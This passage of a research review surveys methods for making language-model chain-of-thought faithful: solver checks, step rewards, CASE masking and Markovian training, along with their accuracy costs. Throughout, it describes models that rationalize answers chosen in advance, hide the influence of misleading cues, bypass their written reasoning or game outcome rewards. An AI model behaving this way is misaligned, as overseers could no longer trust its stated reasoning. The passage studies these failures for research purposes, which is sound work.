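Passing the check is a useful sign that the answer to a logic puzzle is correct, but a weaker one for biomedical questions. Most of the reasoning failed, including much that led to correct answers, most often because it contained ungrounded steps. In tax law, only about one response in seven passed, so the method can't yet be a general requirement there.

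Step 4 resembles the problem it is meant to solve, because a language model looks for premises to justify a step that is already written. Feng and colleagues partly address this by having another language model judge the premises. It rated 84–93% of the commonsense premises acceptable, but only 77–81% necessary. The system also shows the premises to the reader, who can reject them, but a selectively chosen set of true premises could still pass.

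When the model revised its reasoning in response to the checks, the pass rate rose by an average of 12.3 points. Accuracy hardly changed, and fell slightly on logic puzzles. The revisions may have made real reasoning more explicit or made a better case for the same answer. The pass rate doesn't show which happened, because the solver checks the argument without computing the model's answer.

### Training on formally checked reasoning

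Feng and colleagues also used the checks to choose training examples for Qwen2.5-7B. Training the model to imitate reasoning that had passed raised its accuracy on logic puzzles from 47.5% to 51.1%, while training it on randomly chosen reasoning left accuracy at 47.3%. But the model's own reasoning passed the checks slightly less often after training on the passing examples than after training on the random ones. Preference training, which taught the model to prefer passing reasoning to failing reasoning, then raised the pass rate from 23.2% to 27.8%.

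Later work uses formal checks as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) gives a response full reward if every step passes. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, reward each step separately. The model has to state which earlier statements a step uses, what it concludes and which logical rule it applies. The solver then tests whether those statements could be true while the conclusion is false. If they could, the step is invalid. The scores are:

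- 0 if the step has the wrong format
- 0.1 if the conclusion doesn't follow
- 0.3 if it follows, but the model misapplied the rule or made no real progress
- 1 if the step passes every check

The reward for a correct answer goes only to steps that the final conclusion depends on, directly or through other steps, so the model has less incentive to pad its reasoning with valid but irrelevant steps.

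On difficult logic problems, the full method brought Qwen3-8B to 92.6% accuracy and a score of 90.2% for valid steps, meaning steps that apply their rules correctly. Without the step checks, accuracy was still 90.3%, but the score for valid steps was only 57.7%. As with ordinary outcome rewards, a model could answer well without sound reasoning. The gains partly carried over to FOLIO, where the score for valid steps rose from 38.9% to 59.7% and accuracy from 88.9% to 90.9%.

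These problems give their premises in formal logic as well as English, so the model never has to do the translation that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had trouble with. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks leave out ambiguity, unstated background knowledge and meaning that depends on context. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) instead trains a model to write the formal version itself, by contrasting successful attempts with failed ones. It reports that the resulting programs were better grounded and less often vacuous. The gains were largest for models that could already use a solver but did so inconsistently.

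Zhang and colleagues' method also has the main weakness of other step rewards, which is that a model can write a valid proof of an answer it has already chosen. Each response begins with free-form analysis that the solver doesn't check, so the model can reach an answer there before it starts the proof.

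## Hiding the question from the model when it writes the answer

A Python interpreter can't follow a hint in the question because it never receives the question, but many questions can't be expressed as programs. Researchers can restrict a language model in a similar way. The model reads the question and reasons in ordinary language, then has to produce its answer from that reasoning alone.

### The independence condition

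With P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, the restriction is:

p(A | P, C) = p(A | C)

The question may affect the answer only through the reasoning the model writes. Once that reasoning is fixed, changing the question must not change the probability of any answer. If the reasoning supports (A), for example, the model should be equally likely to answer (A) whether or not a professor in the prompt recommends (B).

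This is the exact form of completeness, one of Jia and colleagues' three requirements for faithful reasoning. It isn't enough by itself, because a model that always answers (A) also satisfies it.

### Four training sets and a mask

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pushes a model toward this condition in two stages, the first of which is fine-tuning on four sets of examples. One of the paper's test questions asks which change in Earth's surface is most directly related to the water cycle. The correct option is (A), deposition of sediments, and a tempting wrong option is (D), movement of tectonic plates. The table shows what an example built from this question would look like in each set.

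| Training set | Question | Reasoning supports | Answer | Tokens trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Original | (A) | (A) | Reasoning and answer |
| Altered reasoning | Original | (D) | (D) | Answer only |
| Misleading question | Original, plus an MIT professor's belief in (D) | (A) | (A) | Answer only |
| Empty question | Removed, with the options left in | (A) | (A) | Answer only |

The training loss is the sum of the ordinary prediction losses for the four sets. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote all the reasoning. In the last three sets the loss covers only the answer, so the model never practises writing bad arguments, although it learns to follow them from the second set, as it would in FRODO.

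The third set teaches the model to disregard the professor only when it turns reasoning into an answer, not when it writes the reasoning. This is because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the set's reasoning without the professor's opinion, and the model doesn't train on producing that reasoning.

The second stage is an attention mask like the one Jia and colleagues applied during training updates, but it stays on when the model is in use. Once the model starts its answer, the answer tokens can't attend directly to the hidden part of the question in any layer.

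The mask leaves the answer options visible so that the model can match its conclusion to a letter. On true-or-false questions, it hides only 80% of the question's tokens, because the model has to know which claim it is judging. The model can therefore still use part of those questions directly when it answers, instead of relying only on its written reasoning.

### Results on three models and four benchmarks

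Wang and colleagues combine four tests into one faithfulness score from 0 to 1. Three measure how often the answer changes when they replace the reasoning with dots, truncate it, or substitute reasoning for another answer. The fourth, the direct effect, measures how often the answer changes when they change the question and keep the reasoning, and here a low rate is better. The score is:

faithfulness = ⁴√(dots × truncation × substitution × (1 − direct effect))

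Each cell shows the untuned model's result, then the result with both stages.

| Measure and benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ARC-Easy | 92.2% → 94.4% | 96.4% → 96.6% | 85.6% → 87.4% |
| Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | 86.2% → 86.8% | 91.8% → 90.8% | 72.8% → 74.8% |
| Accuracy, StrategyQA | 60.8% → 76.6% | 74.0% → 78.2% | 60.8% → 62.8% |
| Accuracy, LogiQA | 45.0% → 52.8% | 52.0% → 54.6% | 26.0% → 42.8% |
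| Faithfulness, ARC-Easy | 0.165 → 0.646 | 0.279 → 0.637 | 0.401 → 0.674 |
| Faithfulness, ARC-Challenge | 0.297 → 0.650 | 0.332 → 0.611 | 0.467 → 0.688 |
| Faithfulness, StrategyQA | 0.543 → 0.723 | 0.598 → 0.700 | 0.631 → 0.727 |
| Faithfulness, LogiQA | 0.563 → 0.700 | 0.542 → 0.708 | 0.692 → 0.759 |

CASE had a higher faithfulness score than the untuned model and three fine-tuning methods, including FRODO, in all 12 combinations. Its score was on average 37% higher than that of the best alternative in each combination. Its average accuracy was 74.9%, about the same as that of the most accurate alternative in each combination.

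The accuracy gains come from the fine-tuning. The mask alone left Llama at 61.0% on StrategyQA and lowered the DeepSeek model from 72.8% to 66.6% on ARC-Challenge.

Most of the gain in faithfulness comes from the mask. On ARC-Easy, fine-tuning alone raised Llama's score from 0.165 to 0.217, while the mask alone raised it to 0.627. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because when the question is hidden and the reasoning is a row of dots, the model has little left to go on except the options, so its answer will often change. The high score is therefore largely a direct effect of hiding the question, as are the good results on datasets outside the training data, since the mask works the same way on any dataset.

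None of the four tests plants a misleading cue, so the results don't show whether CASE reduces the influence of a user's suggestion.

### Masking the question or deleting it

Deleting the question before the model answers seems simpler than masking it. Wang and colleagues tried this with the same fine-tuned Llama model, and masking did better on both measures:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, deleted | Accuracy, masked | Faithfulness, deleted | Faithfulness, masked |
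|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 93.8% | 94.4% | 0.374 | 0.646 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.6% | 86.8% | 0.444 | 0.650 |

Deleting the question also discards the model's internal states at the reasoning tokens. These are the numbers that the network computed while writing each token, and it uses them to produce later tokens. After the deletion, the model has to compute new states from the remaining text alone.

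The faithfulness scores are odd, though. An answer computed without the question can't depend on it, so the direct effect should be close to zero after deletion, but on ARC-Easy it was 20.2%, compared with 0.2% for masking. Altered options or random variation between samples might explain part of this. Whatever the cause, a score that ranks deletion so far below masking is a poor measure of the independence condition. The accuracy figures are more informative. They suggest that the visible text and the options were nearly always enough to produce the answer.

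### Markovian training

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) remove the question during training. A process is Markovian if its next step depends only on its current state, and here the state is the reasoning text. The model reads the question and writes a short passage of reasoning, usually limited to between 50 and 150 tokens. The same model then predicts the answer from that passage alone.

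The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

reward = ln p(answer | reasoning) − ln p₀(answer | reasoning₀)

Here p₀ and reasoning₀ come from the frozen copy, and "answer" is the correct answer. If the trained model gives that answer a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.1, the reward is ln 6, or about 1.8. A KL penalty keeps the reasoning close to what the original model might have written, which discourages the trained model from using a private code.

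The researchers trained a second version in the same way but let it see the question when answering. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
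| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by an average of 3.6 points, with most of the drop on MMLU. The comparison with the untrained model is less meaningful because that model's scores are unusually low. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports 85% on GSM8K for the same model with ordinary reasoning, which averaged 179 tokens, whereas Viteri and colleagues allowed it 100 tokens.

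They also corrupted the reasoning in both trained versions. The version without the question lost 25 points more accuracy on ARC-Challenge and about 5 more on GSM8K. This is expected, since the other version can fall back on the question. The difference disappeared on the addition task, where both versions needed the running totals in their reasoning whether or not they could see the question.

Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's reasoning to other models, including the much weaker GPT-2. As training went on, the reasoning made the correct answer more likely for them too. This is fair evidence that the content is in plain language, since GPT-2 is unlikely to be able to decode a sophisticated private code. But a passage that simply states the answer would pass this test just as well.

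Later work has adopted the reward more often than the practice of hiding the question. *RLP* (2025) rewards reasoning for making the next token of ordinary text more likely, but the model still sees all the earlier text when predicting that token, so it can bypass its reasoning.

### Information that passes through the mask

Masking leaves a gap that deletion closes. The model computed its internal states at the reasoning tokens while the question was in view, so those states can contain information from the question that the words don't. The answer tokens can't look at the question, but they can read these states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. What they prove is:

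p(A | P, H) = p(A | H)

H stands for the internal states at the reasoning tokens. The condition on H is weaker than the independence condition, which requires the same of the visible text C.

Their own results may show such a leak. When they masked the whole question on StrategyQA, Llama's direct effect rose from 22.6% to 65.0%. They attribute the rise to the model no longer having access to the claim it must judge, but that can't explain all of it. If the answer depended only on the text, the answers before and after the change would be two draws from the same distribution, and with two options such draws disagree at most half the time. The rest may have come through the internal states, unless the researchers counted unusable answers as changes.

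Other experiments show that models do relay information in this way. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines how a model rates its confidence in an answer it has just given. Blocking the rating token's direct access to the question and answer changed the rating only about 10% of the time, no more than in a control test, because an intermediate token had already collected the information.

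In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had a model reason through a GSM8K problem, copied its internal state at one reasoning token, and inserted that state into a second run with instructions to answer immediately. Without reasoning or an inserted state, Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7% of the problems right. For 99.5% of the problems, including most of those where the written reasoning had gone wrong, at least one copied state led to the correct answer.

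The 99.5% figure is generous because a problem counts as a success if any one of a great many attempts works. The second run could also see the question and often wrote out some reasoning of its own. When the researchers replaced the successful states with random ones of the same size, 20.7% still worked. The failure of the other four-fifths is good evidence that the states carry useful information about the problem, and that the written reasoning leaves some of it out.

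In the follow-up on 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a simple classifier to predict from a single state whether copying it would produce the right answer. Its average AUROC for Llama was 0.84 (guessing would give 0.5). Neither study tested a model with a masked question, so the two studies show that the states could carry a professor's suggestion past the mask, but not how often this happens.

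### Writing down an answer chosen in advance

Deleting the question also can't stop the model from writing reasoning that contains little more than the answer. Suppose the model settles on (B) because a professor recommended it, then writes a one-sided argument ending "so the answer is (B)". The answering step sees only this text and answers (B). The argument is a rationalization, but it meets all three of Jia and colleagues' requirements, because the text determines the answer, the question adds nothing, and changing the text to say (A) would change the answer.

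Hiding the question may even encourage the model to state its answer in the reasoning. If the answer is a letter and the options are hidden too, the reasoning has to name the letter. The printed examples from Markovian training state their results. One works out that the largest frog weighs 120 pounds and the smallest 12, then concludes that the difference is 108. The calculation is correct, but the model needs only the last number to give its answer.

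*Drop the Act* (2026) describes a related behavior in models that can see the question. They continue with redundant derivation even after they could give the eventual correct answer if made to stop and answer. Hiding the question would not remove that extra text.

Viteri and colleagues concede that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and write the reasoning afterwards. They consider this unlikely because of the length limit and the KL penalty, but neither does much to prevent it on a multiple-choice question, since "the answer is (B)" is short and natural English. Their better argument is that a model can't decide in advance on an answer it can't yet compute. Whether it can compute the answer that early depends on the task. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that Llama 3.1 8B, without reasoning, got almost none of a set of multistep arithmetic problems right, but 78% of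 questions that gave someone's schedule and asked when they could have fitted in another activity. The argument also doesn't apply to a suggested answer, which the model can adopt without computing anything.

### Built-in and trained remedies compared

A structural remedy, such as hiding the question, limits what information can reach the answer in every response. Training changes what a model tends to do, so researchers can only measure on test questions how often its answers depend on its written reasoning.

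| Remedy | What is guaranteed | What is only made likely | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program or solver | The result follows from the code | The code represents the question fairly | Calculation and formal rules |
| Answer from the reasoning text alone | The question affects the answer only through visible words | The words are the working and not just a verdict | Problems too hard to solve silently, with short answers |
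| Masked question | Answer tokens can't read the hidden question tokens directly | The visible words, and not the internal states, carry the information | Multiple choice, and true-or-false questions with part of the question showing |
| Factored decomposition | Each subanswer is written without the original prompt | The subquestions are fair and the final answer uses the subanswers | Questions that split into separate facts |
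| Training on free-form reasoning | Nothing about any single answer | Less influence from cues, more disclosure or more reliance, mainly in cases like those in training | Open-ended questions, long documents and conversation |

The structural methods fit fewer tasks because they need a clear boundary between reasoning and answer, and the reasoning has to contain everything the answer requires. This is easy for a sum, but if the task is to edit a long report, the reasoning would have to reproduce most of the report, and hiding the original would then achieve little. Training does not have this restriction, which is its main advantage.

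Hiding the question prevents the model from answering directly from the prompt, but the prompt can still bias the reasoning. Consistency training aims to reduce that bias, and disclosure training aims to make the model report it. A sensible combination would train the model to resist or disclose cues in its reasoning, then have it compute the answer from the reasoning text alone. Testing this combination would require misleading cues, which neither Wang and colleagues nor Viteri and colleagues included in their main evaluations.

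## What each method costs in accuracy

Most of these methods make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. This can lower accuracy, because a model that depends less on its written reasoning can still answer correctly when that reasoning is wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its reasoning leads to the right answer on 80 of them. On 6 of the other 20, its answer doesn't follow its faulty reasoning and is instead a correct guess based directly on the question. Its accuracy is 86%, but would be 80% if its answers always followed its reasoning.

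Now suppose that every prompt includes a user's wrong suggestion. The reasoning still leads to the right answer on 80 questions, but on 15 of those the model abandons its conclusion and gives the suggested answer. The suggestion also ruins the 6 correct guesses. Accuracy falls to 65%, and always following the reasoning would raise it to 80%. In both cases:

cost of full reliance = answers the shortcut rescues − answers it spoils

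Full reliance on the written reasoning lowers accuracy by 6 points on prompts without the wrong suggestion and raises it by 15 points on prompts with it. If a share f of prompts contains a wrong suggestion, the effects cancel when 6(1 − f) = 15f, so full reliance gives higher overall accuracy once f exceeds about 29%.

In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' results, factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought on ordinary prompts, but about 3.5 points more accurate on prompts with biasing cues, averaged over the two kinds of cue. It would therefore be more accurate overall only if about 55% or more of prompts contained such cues, and few real uses are likely to have that many.

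The invented example assumes that the suggestion doesn't change the model's reasoning. If the model argues for the suggested answer, relying more on that argument doesn't help.

### Reported costs

The table gives one result for each method, from the study that tested it. The first figure in each pair is for the baseline.

| Method and study | Model and task | Baseline | Faithfulness measure | Accuracy | Other costs |
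|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training, Chua and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, mainly four question sets | Original model | Biased reasoning rate, untrained cues: 43% → 27% | 62.9% → 61.5% | Fine-tuning on 20,000 examples |
| Counterfactual Simulation Training, Hase and Potts | gpt-oss-120b, four datasets | Original model | G-mean: 31 to 48 points higher | Usually 1–2 points lower | A simulator, and up to ten rewrites per example |
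| Verbalization fine-tuning, Turpin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | No such fine-tuning | Undetected cue use after flawed reinforcement learning: 88% → 6% | 73% → 70%, before that stage | A stronger model to edit the reasoning |
| FRODO, Paul and colleagues | T5-3B, StrategyQA (faithfulness) and four datasets (accuracy) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Indirect effect: 32.2 → 39.9 | 73.7% → 82.9% | Two models to train and run |
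| Sensitivity regularization, Akter and colleagues | Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | Ordinary fine-tuning | Answers changed by altered logic: 22.4% → 85.1% | 81.3% → 80.5% | An editing network and a checker during training |
| Causal importance reward, Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, ReasoningGym | Outcome reward only | Causal importance: higher, no exact figure given | About the same | Ten early answers per response |
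| Expert examples first, Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, eight puzzles | Outcome reward only | Causal importance: about 0.05 → 0.4 | About 30% → 50–63% | 64 or 512 solutions from a stronger model |
| Gradients from reasoning only, Jia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Explicit disclosure of hints: stable, while the baseline's fell | About the same | Extra computation in proportion to length |
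| Step scorer, Uesato and colleagues | 70-billion-parameter model, GSM8K | Outcome scorer | Correct answers with faulty steps: 4.4% → 3.5%; reliance not measured | 85.2% → 85.9% | Human labels for steps |
| Factored decomposition, Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Same base as Claude 1.3, four question sets | Chain of thought | Answers changed by corrupted reasoning: 9.6% → 33.6% | 86.0% → 81.8% | A separate model call for each subquestion |
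| Programs, Lyu and colleagues | Codex, dates and StrategyQA | Chain of thought | Effect of cues not measured | Dates: 59.9% → 81.6%; StrategyQA: 72.5% → 63.0% | An interpreter or solver |
| Markovian training, Viteri and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Same training, question visible | Accuracy lost when the reasoning is corrupted: about 5 points more | 63.3% → 57.1% | A frozen copy of the model during training |
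| CASE, Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | Untuned model | Combined score: 0.297 → 0.650 | 86.2% → 86.8% | 4.55 seconds per question, up from 3.14 (on ARC-Easy) |

Computing costs vary widely. Hase and Potts estimate that a small version of their experiment with gpt-oss-20b costs about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours. Sun and colleagues chose their training examples in advance because scoring faithfulness throughout training would have been too expensive.

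### Why the rows do not form a ranking

The faithfulness column mixes different properties. A method that makes a model disclose cues can't be compared with one that makes its answers change when someone corrupts the reasoning. Even closely related tests often give conflicting results. When Sun and colleagues trained models on one test that alters the reasoning, scores on three similar tests did not improve in 48 of 144 comparisons.

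Whether a method appears to raise or lower accuracy can also depend on the baseline. CASE, which combines fine-tuning with a mask, scored 0.6 points higher than the untuned Llama model on ARC-Challenge. But Wang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model without the mask, and it scored 88.8%, 2 points higher than CASE. With consistency training, the model lost 1.4 points, but the control, which trained on prompts without cues, lost 1.8, so the loss seems to come from further training of any kind.

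Most of the accuracy figures come from prompts without misleading cues. These prompts include cases where a model answers correctly only by bypassing its written reasoning, but leave out many where bypassing it would lead to a wrong answer. The figures therefore overstate how much accuracy a model would lose by relying on its written reasoning when users often suggest wrong answers.

Many of the differences are also too small to interpret. Wang and colleagues used 500 test questions per dataset, which gives a standard error of about 2 points at 75% accuracy, so a gap of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

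A useful comparison would include the original model's accuracy without reasoning, to show how much of the benefit of reasoning remains after training. *LIFT* does this by testing the original model with and without reasoning, and the trained model with reasoning.

### Examples, fine-tuning and activation editing

Some early attempts hardly improved faithfulness at all. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, scored reasoning with a version of the truncation test that tracks the probability of the final answer. They used these scores in three ways:

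- **In-context examples.** They put solved questions with high-scoring reasoning in the prompt and did not train the model.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model on similar examples. In some versions, they sampled ten responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. In others, they kept only the highest-scoring examples across all questions.
- **Activation editing.** For each attention head, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the head's activity whether the reasoning would score above the median. They then shifted the activity of selected heads in the direction that the classifier associated with high scores.

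In-context examples and fine-tuning helped slightly, but the gains did not carry over reliably to other datasets. Activation editing had almost no effect, even though some attention heads predicted the faithfulness scores much better than others. Apparently, a head's activity can predict faithfulness without controlling it.

Ley and colleagues' results support a narrower conclusion than their claim that the field needs fundamentally new methods. In their in-context and fine-tuning experiments, they only selected from reasoning the model had already written. They did not train the model, as FRODO and CASE do, on cases where the same question has different reasoning and a different answer. Choosing the highest-scoring examples across all questions may also have favoured questions the model couldn't answer early, which would mostly teach it about difficult questions.

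### Several methods on the same models

Wang and colleagues compared CASE with three other fine-tuning methods, including FRODO and FoCus, using the same models, prompts and test questions. FoCus extracts the conditions stated in a problem and trains the model on reasoning that uses them. The table shows results on ARC-Challenge and the time per question for Llama on ARC-Easy.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Seconds |
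|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 86.2% | 0.297 | 91.8% | 0.332 | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on correct reasoning | 88.2% | 0.301 | 90.4% | 0.272 | 4.79 |
| FoCus | 83.2% | 0.312 | 89.2% | 0.369 | 3.45 |
| FRODO | 81.4% | 0.565 | 87.6% | 0.188 | 13.71 |
| CASE | 86.8% | 0.650 | 90.8% | 0.611 | 4.55 |

FRODO nearly doubled Llama's faithfulness score but lowered Qwen's by more than 40%, and both models lost more than 4 points of accuracy. Averaged over all three models and four datasets, FRODO's accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as the untuned models' 70.3% but about 4 points below the 74.5% reached by fine-tuning on correct reasoning. CASE averaged 74.9%.

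Wang and colleagues present the second row as the fine-tuning method from Ley and colleagues, but they chose the version that keeps every example with a correct answer, regardless of faithfulness. Its poor scores show that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make reasoning more faithful, but they are weak evidence about whether selecting faithful examples would.

The paper attributes CASE's longer running time to the mask, but the run in the second row took slightly longer without a mask. The fine-tuned models may take longer because they write more.

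The three alternatives also generalized poorly. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, none of the three averaged above 0.366, the untuned models' faithfulness score. CASE, whose mask works on any dataset, averaged 0.650. The team that designed CASE made this comparison, so an independent one would be useful.

### Whether the cost is unavoidable

One position is that a model must give up some accuracy to be faithful. For methods that make the answer depend only on the reasoning, there is a simple argument for this. A model that sees both the prompt P and the reasoning C could always choose to ignore P. With the reasoning held fixed, hiding the prompt therefore can't improve the best accuracy that any model could reach:

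best accuracy using P and C ≥ best accuracy using C alone

Factored decomposition was 3.4 to 5.3 points less accurate than chain of thought on all four question sets. In Markovian training, hiding the question lowered accuracy on MMLU by 13.2 points. Lanham and colleagues suggest that reasoning can be faithful if people choose the model's size and the task carefully, but choosing a smaller model for this reason would often reduce accuracy too.

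The other position is that the loss of accuracy comes from weak training and can disappear. The inequality assumes that the reasoning stays fixed, but training can improve it. In the invented example, 6 of the model's correct answers came from knowledge that its reasoning left out. If the model learned to write that knowledge down and correct its argument, its reasoning would lead to 86 right answers, and relying fully on that reasoning would lose no accuracy.

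The training curves in Yu and colleagues' study support this second view. The model trained with the causal importance reward was less accurate at step 30 than the model trained on outcomes alone, but it eventually caught up. The same happened in three further runs, with accuracy averaged over eight responses to each question. Anyone who had stopped training early would have reported a loss of accuracy that disappeared with more training. The gains from expert examples also support this view.

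Results from Wang and colleagues show that the cost can also depend on how much of the question a method hides. On StrategyQA, they varied the share of the question that CASE masked:

| Share of question masked | Accuracy | Answers changed when dots replace the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.8% | 32.6% |
| 50% | 74.4% | 85.2% |
| 80% | 76.6% | 93.0% |
| 100% | 71.4% | 95.0% |

The model became more accurate as it relied more on its reasoning, but accuracy fell back once the mask also hid the claim to be judged. The initial gain is compatible with the inequality, because a real model doesn't make the best possible use of the question.

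The argument that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable doesn't apply to disclosure, because a model can admit a cue's influence without changing its answer, so any loss must come from the training. Hase and Potts suspect that also training for correct answers would remove the loss of 1 to 2 points they found, but they did not test this. Chua and colleagues avoided one side effect of consistency training, a slight drop in instruction following, by including ordinary instructions in the training data. On MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions, the original model scored 8.35, the model trained without ordinary instructions scored 8.25, and the model trained with them scored 8.41.

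The evidence that the accuracy loss can be eliminated is strongest for tasks where the model can write out all its working. Markovian training, for example, lost no accuracy on addition. The evidence is weaker for questions that depend on many small pieces of knowledge. Markovian training lost the most accuracy on MMLU, and factored decomposition lost the most on OpenBookQA's science questions. Longer reasoning or better subquestions might recover that accuracy, but neither study showed that they would. Matching ordinary accuracy with the causal importance reward doesn't show that a model could do the same while relying entirely on its reasoning, because the reward still lets the model bypass that reasoning.
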